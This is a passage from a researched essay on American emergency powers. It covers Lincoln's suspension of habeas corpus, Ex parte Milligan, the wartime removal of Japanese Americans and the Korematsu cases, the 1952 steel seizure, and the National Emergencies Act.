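Taney's main argument was that the clause appears among the limits on legislative power, whereas Article II, which sets out the president's powers in detail, does not mention habeas corpus. He also relied on English history. Parliament had taken the power to suspend habeas corpus from the Crown after a long struggle, and he thought it would be odd if the Americans had given their president a power that the British monarch lacked. Precedent also supported him. When Thomas Jefferson thought that Aaron Burr's conspiracy might justify a suspension, he put the matter to Congress, and nobody suggested that he could act alone. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1807 that it was "for the legislature to say" whether public safety required a suspension.

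The location of the clause is weaker evidence than it looks because some other clauses in the same list are not aimed only at Congress, as Justia's *Habeas Corpus Suspension* indicates. The rule against granting titles of nobility, for example, binds the president too. The drafting history is also ambiguous. An early proposal at the Constitutional Convention forbade suspension "by the Legislature" except on urgent occasions, and the final text dropped the reference to the legislature. The change may have opened the power to the president, or it may only have removed words that nobody thought necessary. The ratification debates support the view that the power belongs to Congress. The Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 68* describes how Edmund Randolph, defending the Constitution in Virginia, explained the clause as an exception to Congress's power to regulate the courts. That explanation makes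 sense only if Congress held the power to suspend.

When Congress met, Lincoln answered in his *July 4th Message to Congress* that the Constitution does not specify who may suspend habeas corpus, and that the clause was "plainly made for a dangerous emergency". The framers could not have meant the danger to run its course until Congress assembled, he argued, since a rebellion might prevent Congress from assembling at all. His attorney general, Edward Bates, added a formal opinion that in a great insurrection the president may arrest people who are dealing with the rebels.

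This argument is good for the first weeks but weaker after that, because Lincoln himself had chosen July 4 as the date for Congress to convene. Congress could probably have met in May, once the capital was secure. It was also in session for much of the next two years, while Lincoln kept suspending the writ without its express permission.

The Supreme Court has never decided who can suspend habeas corpus. The Heritage Foundation's *Suspension of Habeas Corpus* cites *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), a case about a US citizen held as an enemy combatant, as confirmation that the power belongs to Congress. But nobody in that case claimed to have suspended the writ, so the Court did not have to rule on the question.

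### "All the laws but one"

The July message also contains a famous defense of breaking the law in a crisis. With nearly a third of the states resisting every federal law, Lincoln asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted, and the government collapse, to keep that one from being violated. He suggested that letting the government fall might itself break his oath of office.

People who quote the passage often leave out what follows, where Lincoln wrote that this question had not actually arisen because "it was not believed that any law was violated". He was arguing both that the suspension was lawful and that it would have been justified even if it was not. He was less confident about some of his other measures, such as enlarging the regular army and navy, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. He said he had done this "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that Congress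 would ratify it.

The necessity argument depends on the factual claim that breaking one law would save the others. This was plausible in Maryland in April 1861, but it became harder to believe as the army used the same power further from the fighting. Taney would also have disputed that only one law was broken. In his view, the soldiers who held Merryman had violated several constitutional guarantees besides habeas corpus, including the rules on warrants, due process and speedy trial, which even Congress could not suspend.

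In August 1861 Congress passed an act approving Lincoln's orders "respecting the army and navy" and his calling out of the militia, giving them the same force as if it had authorized them beforehand. The act did not mention habeas corpus, and a resolution that did never passed, so Williams's statement that Congress ratified Lincoln's actions in all respects is too broad. In 1863 the Supreme Court treated the act as support for another of Lincoln's early measures, the blockade of southern ports, which it upheld by 5 to 4.

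### The Habeas Corpus Act of 1863

On September 24, 1862, Lincoln extended the suspension to anyone in military custody anywhere in the country. The same proclamation made people who discouraged enlistment, resisted the draft or engaged in "any disloyal practice" subject to martial law and trial by military commission, a panel of army officers with no jury.

Congress passed the Habeas Corpus Act on March 3, 1863, 22 months after Lincoln's first suspension order. The act provided that the president "is authorized" to suspend the writ during the rebellion whenever he judged that public safety required it. The phrase could mean that Congress was giving him the power or that he already had it, so members who disagreed about this could vote for the same bill. The act also gave officials a defense against lawsuits over arrests that the president had ordered.

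In return, Congress limited how long the army could hold people. The secretaries of state and war had to give federal judges lists of the civilians they held from states where the federal courts still worked normally. If a grand jury finished its session without indicting a prisoner on the list, the judge had to release him once he took an oath and, if the judge required it, gave a bond for good behavior. An officer who refused to obey the judge could go to prison. If the government failed to supply a list within twenty days, the prisoner could petition for release on the same terms.

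Under the act, the government could jail a suspect immediately and without explanation, but could not hold him indefinitely on suspicion alone. A court with a grand jury of ordinary citizens would review each case within months. On September 15, 1863, Lincoln suspended the writ nationwide again, this time citing the act.

The Confederate Congress had acted sooner. It voted in February 1862 to let Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, suspend the writ, before he had done so. When it renewed this power that October, it set an expiry date of February 1863, and a further renewal in 1864 lapsed after about six months. Unlike Lincoln, Davis had a legislature in session nearby when he first needed its approval. Even so, his government was in at least as much military danger as Lincoln's, and it got permission first and accepted expiry dates.

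### Whom the army arrested

The historian Mark Neely found the military's arrest records so chaotic when researching his 1991 book *The Fate of Liberty* that he thought nobody would ever know the exact number of arrests. Smith's (1991) review of the book, *Lincoln as Pragmatist, or Civil War Constitutional History from "the Bottom Up"*, reports 864 arrests in the first ten months, when the State Department ran the system. Correction History's *Portals to Hell* gives an official count of 13,535 between February 1862 and April 1865, which Neely thinks is too low. His *Lincoln and the Constitution* (2018) puts the total at 15,000 or more.

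Most of the prisoners came from the Confederacy or border states such as Missouri, and few from further north. EBSCO's *Civil War and race relations* lists blockade-runners, deserters and draft dodgers among the main groups. Others had sold liquor to soldiers or cheated the army on contracts. Neely concluded that the great majority had done something other than criticize the war, and he found no partisan motive in any of Lincoln's suspensions.

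Neely's findings have largely answered the old charge that Lincoln jailed his political opponents wholesale, but they do not settle whether the arrests were justified. Someone accused of smuggling needs a hearing as much as someone accused of sedition, and perhaps more, since the dispute is more likely to be about facts. Neely's account of Missouri is harsh. According to the reviews of his book published by TCU, troops there abused Union sympathizers as well as secessionists, and Lincoln failed to restrain them.

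Neely also discovered that by 1864 the army was using a form of water torture to extract confessions from suspected deserters, some of whom turned out to be civilians. One prisoner, James Buckley, said that guards had hosed him for two hours until his skin broke. Historians know about the practice mainly because some victims were British subjects, and the British minister in Washington, Lord Lyons, demanded explanations that the State Department did not dare refuse. American prisoners had no foreign government to protest for them, and the suspension of habeas corpus had taken away the hearing at which they might have complained to a judge.

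A few arrests were for speech. In April 1863 General Ambrose Burnside, who commanded the army in Ohio and nearby states, announced that he would no longer tolerate "declaring sympathies with the enemy". Clement Vallandigham, a Democratic former congressman, attacked the administration in a speech on May 1, probably hoping to be arrested. Soldiers broke into his house at night and arrested him, and a military commission convicted him. Lincoln banished him to the Confederacy. Ohio Democrats nominated him for governor anyway, but he lost heavily.

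According to *The Perils of Executive Power*, the case alarmed far more people than the thousands of arrests in the border states. Lincoln defended it in a public letter to Erastus Corning, a New York Democrat. In it he asked his well-known question, whether he must shoot a "simple-minded soldier boy" who deserts and spare the agitator who persuaded him to. Neely points to other passages, in which Lincoln wrote that a man who "stands by and says nothing" when others discuss the government's peril is sure to help the enemy, as is one who supports his country with "buts" and "ifs". Neely considers these threats against a loyal opposition, though he notes that Lincoln wrote them when Robert E. Lee's army was about to invade the North.

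### *Ex parte Milligan*

Lambdin Milligan was a lawyer and Democrat who had lived in Indiana for twenty years and never served in the military. Soldiers arrested him at home on October 5, 1864. The army accused him of joining a secret society, the Sons of Liberty, that planned to seize arsenals, free Confederate prisoners and overthrow the government. A military commission in Indianapolis convicted him and sentenced him to hang. In January 1865 a federal grand jury met in the same city and finished its session without indicting him. On May 10, nine days before the execution date, Milligan petitioned the federal court under the 1863 act. Its two judges disagreed and sent the case to the Supreme Court. President Andrew Johnson changed the sentence to life imprisonment.

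The government's lawyers argued that martial law is the will of the commanding officer, who becomes "supreme legislator, supreme judge, and supreme executive" and alone can judge whether martial law is necessary. In April 1866 all nine justices ordered Milligan's release, but they split 5 to 4 on the reasons, which they gave in December.

In *Ex parte Milligan*, the Supreme Court held that the military may not try civilians where the civilian courts are open and working. Justice David Davis, who had managed Lincoln's campaign for the 1860 nomination, wrote for the majority. He accepted that where there is actual fighting and war has closed the courts, the army may govern until they reopen, because some authority must. But he wrote that "martial law cannot arise from a threatened invasion". Indiana's courts had never closed, so no military commission could try Milligan there, and Congress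 could not have authorized one.

Chief Justice Salmon Chase, joined by three colleagues, thought the majority went too far. He agreed that Milligan had to go free, but only the 1863 act was needed to decide the case, because a grand jury had met without indicting Milligan and the act clearly left any trial to civilian courts. Chase then argued that Congress could have authorized the commission under its power to wage war. Confederate raiders had entered Indiana in 1863, and the alleged plot was serious. Courts might be open and still be "wholly incompetent to avert threatened danger", and in some places the judges and marshals might side with the rebels. In his view, Congress should decide when the danger was great enough, and voters could punish it if it abused the power.

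The majority's test is practical because a judge can easily find out whether the courts in Indianapolis are open. It is much harder to assess how dangerous a secret society is, and judges who try usually end up deferring to the army. Chase's best point is that a court can be open but useless. Davis replied that the government could already arrest a conspirator, "confine him closely" and bring him to trial when it was ready. Preventing an uprising required detaining Milligan but not hanging him on nine days' notice.

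### One remedy or every right

Davis replied that the Constitution allows the government to suspend the privilege of one writ, but not the rights to a jury, a lawyer or free speech. People on both sides of later emergencies have often missed this distinction. The drafters, Davis wrote, "limited the suspension to one great right" and left the others in force. He called the Constitution a law "for rulers and people, equally in war and in peace", and said that no idea had more harmful consequences than the idea that its provisions lapse in a crisis. Davis also wrote in the opinion that a power to suspend habeas corpus is essential to every government, which is consistent with his other statements because the Constitution itself provides for that exception.

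The justices disagreed about how much the exception covers. The majority said that a suspension "does not authorize the arrest of any one" and only denies the prisoner a way to challenge his detention, while Chase's group thought that it also lets the executive make arrests. Tyler (2012) offers historical evidence that by the founding period the privilege had come to mean a general right of citizens not to be held without charges for criminal or national security purposes, unless there was a valid suspension. If she is right, suspending the writ removes much more than a court hearing, and Davis understated the exception. But even on her account, suspension concerns only detention. It does not support punishing a speech or holding a trial without a jury, so the treatment of Vallandigham needed some other justification.

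### The Civil War as a precedent

Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus is the best example for defenders of emergency powers. The rebellion was plain to everyone, and more than 600,000 soldiers died in it. It met the Constitution's condition for suspending the writ, Congress eventually agreed, and voters re-elected Lincoln in 1864. Neely judges wartime governments by whether the president won the war, whether the measures were proportionate, whether officials kept to the original targets, and whether the measures stopped when the threat did. Lincoln won the war, but that doesn't show that the arrests helped. The evidence that they did is strongest for Maryland, where Neely thinks the early arrests helped keep the state in the Union.

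The Supreme Court decided *Milligan*, the critics' strongest precedent, a year after the fighting ended. Justice Davis admitted that during the war "the temper of the times did not allow that calmness in deliberation" which a legal question needs. In February 1864, the Court had held in Vallandigham's case that it had no jurisdiction to review a military commission. By the end of the war the Union army had tried at least 4,271 civilians by commission, by Williams's count, and it tried another 1,435 during Reconstruction, some after *Milligan*. Teaching American History's *Ex parte Milligan* cites the timing as a sign of how hard it is to limit executive power during an emergency. Milligan spent about eighteen months in custody. He later sued the officers responsible, and in 1871 a jury awarded him five dollars.

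Neely thinks the decision had little practical effect and points out that it did not protect civilians in the two world wars. In 1942 the Supreme Court let a military commission try German saboteurs, one of whom claimed to be an American citizen, because it considered them enemy combatants, not civilians. But Teaching American History notes that lawyers have kept using *Milligan*, including in cases about terrorism suspects after 2001. *Milligan* also supported the 1946 ruling against military trials in Hawaii, though that ruling, like *Milligan* itself, came after the war was over.

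Johnson restored the writ in most of the North in December 1865, and the 1863 act expired with the rebellion. Lincoln had claimed that a president may suspend habeas corpus without Congress, but every suspension since the war has rested on a statute. The statute that Ulysses Grant used against the Ku Klux Klan had an expiry date.

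## The removal and detention of Japanese Americans, 1942–1946

During the Second World War the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and held most of them in camps. The majority of those removed were American citizens, and the government did not charge them with any crime. Nobody had suspended habeas corpus on the mainland, and the civilian courts stayed open. Unlike Lincoln in 1861, Franklin Roosevelt had a statute supporting him within weeks of authorizing the removal, and the Supreme Court reviewed the program while it was still running. The president, Congress and the Court each accepted the army's claim of military necessity without testing it.

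### Executive Order 9066 and General DeWitt's orders

Japan bombed the Pearl Harbor naval base in Hawaii on December 7, 1941. By early March 1942 its forces had taken Guam, Hong Kong, Manila and Singapore, and many people on the West Coast expected an attack there. Lobbyists from western states, many of them representing nativist groups or competing businesses, pressed Washington to remove everyone of Japanese descent, according to the National Archives' *Executive Order 9066*. An official of a California vegetable growers' association admitted to a magazine that his group had selfish reasons for wanting them removed. Justice Department lawyers objected to the removal on constitutional grounds, so the army carried it out.

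Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066 on February 19, 1942. It allowed the secretary of war, and any commander he chose, to mark out military areas "from which any or all persons may be excluded". The order mentioned no ethnic group, required no evidence or hearing, and had no expiry date. The next day Secretary of War Henry Stimson gave this power over the western states to Lieutenant General John DeWitt.

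On March 2 DeWitt declared the whole coastal region a military area, but he did not want to impose restrictions until he could enforce them. On March 21 Congress made it a crime to disobey a commander's restrictions in a military area, with up to a year in prison and a $5,000 fine. DeWitt had not yet written the orders that the law would enforce. Senator Robert Taft called the bill the "sloppiest" criminal law he had ever seen but did not try to stop it.

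Three days later DeWitt imposed a curfew from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. on German, Italian and Japanese nationals and on all citizens of Japanese ancestry. Citizens of German or Italian ancestry were exempt. He also issued the first of 108 exclusion orders, each removing all people of Japanese ancestry from one district. Nearly 5,000 people had already moved inland on their own, but on March 27 DeWitt forbade the rest to leave the coastal area without permission. After that, the only lawful way out was through an army "assembly center". From there the army sent families to ten fenced and guarded camps in remote places, run by a new civilian agency, the War Relocation Authority.

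### The curfew case

Gordon Hirabayashi, a student at the University of Washington, believed that he would waive his rights as a citizen if he obeyed the curfew and removal orders. He ignored the curfew, and in May 1942 he went to the FBI and told agents that he would not register for removal. A jury convicted him on both counts, and the judge imposed two three-month sentences to run at the same time. This allowed the Supreme Court to uphold the sentences by ruling on the curfew alone, and it left the exclusion order for later.

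In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (June 1943), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld Hirabayashi's conviction for violating the curfew. Chief Justice Harlan Stone called distinctions based on ancestry "odious to a free people", but asked only whether Congress and the military commander had a reasonable basis for thinking the curfew necessary. He concluded that they did, citing, among other facts, Japan's claim to many American-born children as its citizens and the roughly 10,000 children whose parents had sent them to Japan for some of their schooling. He also cited the group's isolation from white society, while acknowledging that American laws had helped cause it by barring Japanese immigrants from citizenship and, in several states, from owning land.

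No witness had testified to the danger. The government's lawyers conceded that the trial record contained no comprehensive account of the facts behind the orders, and asked the justices to take judicial notice of those facts, which means accepting them without proof. Stone also gave weight to the agreement between Congress and the military, but Congress had relied largely on the War Department's letters and DeWitt's proclamation, so its judgment was hardly independent.

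### *Korematsu* and *Endo*

Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, stayed in San Leandro, near Oakland, after DeWitt ordered people of Japanese ancestry to leave the area. A judge put him on probation for five years, but the army took him into custody. On December 18, 1944, the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for staying by 6 to 3.

Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) is an early source of strict scrutiny. He wrote that restrictions on a single racial group are "immediately suspect" and that courts must give them "the most rigid scrutiny", but he did not apply that standard. He wrote that the Court could not reject the military's finding that it was impossible to separate the loyal from the disloyal quickly, whereas strict scrutiny would have required the government to prove it. Black also noted that about 5,000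 citizens had since refused to swear unqualified allegiance, but officials had asked them while holding them in camps.

Black limited the ruling to the order to leave and said Korematsu's case did not raise the question of detention. Justice Owen Roberts dissented, arguing that the two could not be separated. One order forbade Korematsu to leave the area, and another forbade him to stay unless he was in an assembly center, so he could obey both only by going to what Roberts called a prison.

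Justice Frank Murphy's dissent attacked the claim of urgency. DeWitt issued his first exclusion order nearly four months after Pearl Harbor, and the army did not remove the last people until almost eleven months after the attack. During that time, nobody of Japanese ancestry who was still free was accused of espionage or sabotage. In Britain, tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian nationals in six months and interned only 2,000. DeWitt's official report described the absence of sabotage as "a disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage was coming, which meant that nothing Japanese Americans did could have cleared them.

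On the same day the Court unanimously freed Mitsuye Endo, a citizen from Sacramento who had petitioned for habeas corpus in July 1942. The government conceded that she was loyal but still required her to apply for leave and meet a long set of conditions, and it refused leave to anyone going to a place where "community sentiment" was unfavorable. In *Ex parte Mitsuye Endo* (1944), Justice William Douglas reasoned that Executive Order 9066 aimed only at preventing espionage and sabotage, so it did not authorize detaining someone the government admitted was no threat. He did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such detention if Congress clearly authorized it.

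The habeas corpus petition succeeded, but only after 29 months. The day before the ruling, the army announced that it would lift the general exclusion. Stimson had told Roosevelt's cabinet in May 1944 that no military reason for the exclusion remained, but Roosevelt waited until after the November election to end it. The last camp, Tule Lake in California, closed in March 1946.

### Jackson's "loaded weapon"

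Justice Robert Jackson had voted to uphold the curfew in 1943 but now dissented. He was more concerned about the Court's ruling than the army's order. He wrote that an unlawful military order usually ends with the emergency, and the next commander can revoke it. But once judges declare that the Constitution permits the order, the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon", ready for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

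As evidence, Justice Robert Jackson pointed out that the justices had insisted in 1943 that they were deciding only about a curfew, yet in 1944 the majority cited that decision as the reason it had to uphold the exclusion. Justice Wiley Rutledge privately told his colleagues he had known that if he accepted the curfew, he would have to accept detention, according to HistoryNet.

Jackson also explained that review had failed because no court had taken evidence on whether the orders were necessary, which left the justices with only DeWitt's "unsworn, self-serving statement". He thought courts would always face this problem, because armies act on secret information and on assumptions that nobody can prove in court. He concluded that courts should not judge military necessity, but should refuse to enforce orders that violate the Constitution.

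Jackson's rule would have given limited protection. He would have reversed Korematsu's conviction, but he did not think courts should have stopped the army from carrying out the removal, so soldiers could still have forced Korematsu to leave. Murphy's approach would have protected people more, since he thought judges could examine a general's reasons and reject bad ones, as he had done using little more than published documents.

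### The case for deference in the 1940s

The justices who upheld the orders had serious reasons. In early 1942 nobody could rule out a Japanese raid on the West Coast, where factories were building a large share of the country's warplanes. Stone argued that the extent of the danger from sabotage "could be definitely known only after the event", so if judges demanded proof first, the government would always act too late. He compared the curfew to fire lines around a burning building, which also restrict people who have done nothing wrong.

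Douglas, who agreed with Stone in the curfew case, argued that where "the peril is great and the time is short" the army may temporarily have to treat people as a group. He added that judges should assess an order by what officials knew when they gave it. In *Korematsu*, Justice Felix Frankfurter argued that the Constitution grants the power to wage war as plainly as it grants rights, so a reasonable military measure is constitutional even if it would be illegal in peacetime. He wrote that finding a measure constitutional did not mean approving of it, and that Congress and the president would have to answer for it because it was "their business, not ours."

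Even Murphy accepted much of this argument. He agreed that the fear of invasion was real and that judges lack the training to overrule commanders lightly. The argument is strongest for the curfew in March 1942 and weakest for holding infants and elderly people in Utah two years later. It assumes that the general made a military judgment, that he made it because time was short, and that the government told the Court what it knew.

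### What the government knew and withheld

The government's own specialists disagreed with DeWitt. Kenneth Ringle, an officer in the Office of Naval Intelligence, reported that only a small percentage of Japanese Americans posed a potential threat, and that the authorities had already identified or detained the most dangerous. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission, which monitored radio signals, had discredited reports that Japanese Americans were signaling to enemy submarines. In May 2011 Neal Katyal, then acting solicitor general (the government's chief advocate in the Supreme Court), admitted that his wartime predecessor had not told the justices any of this. He wrote in *Confession of Error* that Justice Department lawyers had warned that silence about the Ringle report "might approximate the suppression of evidence".

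The government's lawyers gave a partial answer in the 1980s, according to *Arguments Given in Hirabayashi Case*. They said the navy had circulated Ringle's report with a disclaimer that it was not the navy's final view, and that the Court had received a shorter version as an unsigned article in *Harper's* magazine. But a judge gives much less weight to an anonymous magazine article than to an intelligence report that the government's own lawyer submits.

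The concealment in *Korematsu* is easier to trace, because drafts of the government's brief survive. The government's lawyers first wrote in a footnote that DeWitt's account of illegal radio transmitters and signaling was "in conflict with information in the possession of the Department of Justice". The solicitor general, Charles Fahy, softened this to a conflict with the department's "views". The version the Court received mentioned no conflict. Two Justice Department lawyers, Edward Ennis and John Burling, had protested in writing. Burling called DeWitt's statements "intentional falsehoods", because the FCC had told DeWitt in detail that it had found no illegal transmissions.

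Ennis and Burling knew that the War Department had misled them about the report's release, and Ennis knew that it had rewritten parts of the text. But they had seen only selected pages of the original, and they did not know that DeWitt had first given a different reason for the removal. He had sent the original to Washington in April 1943, weeks before the justices heard the curfew case. In it he wrote that the problem was "not that there was insufficient time" to identify the disloyal. He thought the army could never identify them, however long it took. This was a belief about race, and it contradicted the government's argument that there had been no time for hearings. War Department officials proposed some 55 changes and got DeWitt to accept a revised text, which omitted the words about time and added that "time was of the essence". An officer then certified that he had watched the drafts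 of the original burn.

Murphy quoted the inserted phrase in his dissent to refute it, not knowing that it wasn't DeWitt's. During the *Korematsu* argument, Frankfurter had asked Fahy whether an order would be valid if the general had admitted to acting out of hostility under cover of war. Fahy said it would not, and assured him that DeWitt's report showed nothing of the kind. The Court's deference had a limit, but the justices could not tell that the government had exceeded it.

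People usually defend judicial deference by arguing that the executive knows more than judges do. Here, parts of the executive did know more, and what they knew contradicted the man the Court deferred to. Later cases about dangerous technology raise the same problem of secret evidence.

### The reopened convictions

The researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found the surviving copy of DeWitt's original report in the National Archives in 1982. The historian Peter Irons had already found the Justice Department memos. In 1983 Korematsu, Hirabayashi and Minoru Yasui, a lawyer also prosecuted for breaking the curfew, asked federal courts for writs of *coram nobis*. This rare order lets a court undo a conviction for a fundamental error of fact after the sentence is over.

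The government offered to have Korematsu's conviction set aside without any findings about its conduct, but Judge Marilyn Patel refused. In *Court Reverses Korematsu Conviction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 1984), she found that the government had knowingly withheld information from the courts on the critical question of military necessity. She vacated the conviction but explained that she could correct only errors of fact, so the Supreme Court's legal ruling still stood. The government did not appeal, so the justices had no occasion to reconsider that ruling.

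Hirabayashi got a fuller hearing, with Ennis among the witnesses. On appeal, the government agreed that DeWitt had acted on racist views and had not judged that time was short. It argued that the justices should have known this in 1943 from the record, so suppressing the evidence had made no difference. In *Hirabayashi v. US* (1987), the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument, noting that the evidence of DeWitt's racism in the 1943 record was mostly a newspaper clipping, and vacated both of Hirabayashi's convictions. An Oregon court vacated Yasui's conviction without making findings on government misconduct, and he died while still seeking them.

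### The federal commission and redress

Congress set up the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians in 1980. It heard more than 720 witnesses and published its report, *Personal Justice Denied* (Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, 1982), in December 1982. The commissioners unanimously concluded that military necessity had not justified the removal, and blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". Some of their best evidence came from Hawaii, which was closer to Japan and had already been bombed. More than a third of its people were of Japanese ancestry, yet the authorities there took fewer than 2,000 of them into custody.

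Defenders of the removal have since pointed to decoded cables from 1941 in which Tokyo told its diplomats to recruit agents in the United States, including among Japanese Americans. The cables gave reason to investigate particular people, as the FBI did, but they do not support DeWitt's claim that no investigation could ever tell who was loyal.

In *Personal Justice Denied Part 2* (1983), the commission recommended an apology and $20,000 for each survivor, though its vice-chair, Representative Daniel Lungren, opposed the payments. Congress approved both the apology and the payments in 1988. The government eventually paid about 82,000 people, roughly $1.6 billion in all, but many of those who had lost the most had already died. The commission had estimated the losses at $1.3 billion in property and $2.7 billion in income, in 1983 dollars.

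The legal authority also outlived the war. President Gerald Ford formally ended Executive Order 9066 only in 1976, and Congress repealed the 1942 penalties the same year. A 1971 law forbids detaining citizens except under an act of Congress. This limits a president acting alone, but Congress could still authorize detention, and in 1942 it passed the law the army wanted in less than two weeks.

### The Supreme Court's statement in 2018

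The Court returned to *Korematsu* in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), when it upheld, by 5 to 4, a presidential proclamation restricting entry from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that in both cases the government invoked a vague security threat, there was strong evidence of hostility to a group, and officials kept their own agencies' assessments secret. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that *Korematsu* had nothing to do with the case. He wrote that forcing citizens into camps because of their race was unlike a policy, neutral on its face, about which foreigners may enter. He added that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and, borrowing Jackson's words, that it had no place in law under the Constitution.

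Lawyers disagreed about whether Roberts's remarks overruled *Korematsu*. A court's remarks on matters it does not need to decide are normally not binding, and Roberts himself had said *Korematsu* was irrelevant. The Court largely settled the question in its 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions, where it wrote that it had overruled *Korematsu*.

It is harder to say what the Court overruled. Katyal (2019) argued that in *Trump v. Hawaii* the justices overturned *Korematsu* and revived it in the same opinion. He was not neutral, having argued the losing side, but the opinion gives his claim some support. Roberts condemned the use of race to send citizens to camps, but not the habit of accepting the government's account of a danger. In upholding the entry restrictions, he asked only whether they were plausibly related to their stated purpose. He also left *Hirabayashi* in place,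 although the *Korematsu* majority had taken its deferential test from that decision.

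## The steel seizure of 1952 and the emergency statutes, up to the 2025 tariffs

In 1952, less than eight years after the Supreme Court let the army remove people from their homes in *Korematsu*, it ruled against a president who had claimed an emergency during the Korean War. Harry Truman had taken over most of the country's steel mills, and the Court made him give them back less than eight weeks later. The main legal difference was that Congress had backed the removals of the 1940s with a criminal statute but had refused to give presidents the power Truman used.

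### Truman's seizure of the steel mills

The steel companies and the United Steelworkers union failed to agree on a new contract at the end of 1951. The union put off its strike while a federal wage board tried to settle the dispute, then called a nationwide strike for just after midnight on April 9, 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and a few hours before the deadline Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government.

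Truman argued that nearly all weapons contain steel, so any stoppage would immediately endanger the soldiers in Korea. His lawyers told the courts that even a brief strike would put the nation at risk, and that the president had "inherent power" to prevent it. They admitted that no statute authorized the seizure. Two laws let presidents take property under certain conditions, though Truman had not met those conditions. His lawyers called the procedure in one of the laws, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

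Truman could instead have sought an order under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 sending the strikers back to work for 80 days. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that Congress had passed the act over his veto and that many people considered it anti-labor. In his defense, the union had already worked for more than three months without a contract, longer than the act would have required. Still, he could hardly say that seizing the mills was the only way to keep them open.

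On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black, who had written the *Korematsu* majority opinion, wrote the opinion of the Court. He reasoned that a president's power must come from a statute or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed emergency seizures in labor disputes. The president's command of the armed forces did not extend to settling a strike at home. Black concluded that the Constitution gives the power to make laws "to the Congress alone in both good and bad times".

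Black did not dispute that a strike would be dangerous, but he held that the danger did not give Truman a power that belonged to Congress. Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two colleagues dissented because they thought the emergency justified the seizure. The majority was also divided in its reasoning. The five justices who agreed with Black each wrote separately, and Louis Fisher, in an encyclopedia entry on the case, counts only Black and William Douglas as insisting that a president must always have specific authority to seize property.

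After the ruling, the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days. Defense officials complained of lost production, but the national catastrophe that Truman's lawyers had called inevitable did not happen.

### Jackson's three categories of presidential power

Lawyers now cite Robert Jackson's separate opinion far more often than Black's. As Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had defended Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of an aircraft plant in California, and Truman's lawyers cited that seizure as a precedent. Jackson replied that a judge cannot treat an advocate's press statements as legal authority, "even if the advocate was himself".

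Jackson argued in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* that a president's powers grow or shrink depending on what Congress has done. He distinguished three situations and admitted that the grouping was "somewhat over-simplified".

A president is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorization, because he then has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. In 1940, for example, Roosevelt gave Britain old American destroyers in exchange for bases, and his lawyers relied on a statute that allowed the transfer. If a court strikes down an act that Congress authorized, it usually means no part of the federal government has the power to do it.

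When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". He can rely only on his own powers, and Congress may share those powers or simply not object. Jackson gave Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus as an example, and thought that such disputes depend more on events than on legal theory.

A president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. He can then win in court only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Roosevelt lost such a case in 1935, after he removed a member of the Federal Trade Commission contrary to Congress's policy. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category too, because Congress had provided three procedures for such situations and Truman had used none of them.

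It is hard to tell whether Congress has stayed silent or implicitly refused. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court found that no statute authorized the president to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran. It upheld the suspension anyway because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements, which shows how a lenient judge can treat inaction as consent.

Truman's lawyers had also asked the Court to recognize a general power to meet emergencies. Jackson answered that the framers knew what emergencies were and had provided only for suspending habeas corpus. He suspected they had foreseen that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies", because a president who gains power by declaring emergencies is likely to declare more of them. His main evidence was Germany between the wars, where the constitution let the president suspend rights without parliament's agreement. German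 governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, and Hitler then used it to abolish the rights permanently. Britain gave its ministers enormous powers in both world wars, but Parliament granted them and could dismiss the ministers. Jackson admitted that a few foreign examples might be inconclusive, but he concluded from them that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when "their control is lodged elsewhere than in the Executive who ...".

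### The National Emergencies Act

Truman's order to seize the mills cited a national emergency that he had proclaimed in December 1950 because of the Korean War. It was still in force more than twenty years later. According to Becky Little of History.com, a Senate committee formed in 1973 found that Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 and two emergencies that Richard Nixon had declared were also still in force. Presidents could still use standby statutes because of crises that had ended long before.

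Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop this. The act ended the powers that depended on the four old emergencies and set rules for new ones. A president must formally declare a national emergency and name the statutes he intends to use. The act does not define an emergency, and nobody has to approve the declaration. The president can then use the powers in those statutes, subject to any conditions they set.

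Goitein (2025) counted 137 of these standby powers, while Michigan Public (2025) reported a Brennan Center total of 150. The larger figure probably includes 13 powers that are available only when Congress declares an emergency, which the Brennan Center (2019) listed separately. Some of the standby powers are minor, such as waiving highway weight limits for trucks carrying jet fuel. Others would let a president take over communications facilities or suspend the ban on testing chemical and biological agents on people without their knowledge. *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* (Healy 2024) reports that presidents had apparently never used nearly 70 percent of the powers on the Brennan Center's list. But *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) estimates that nearly 100 have no meaningful condition except the declaration itself.

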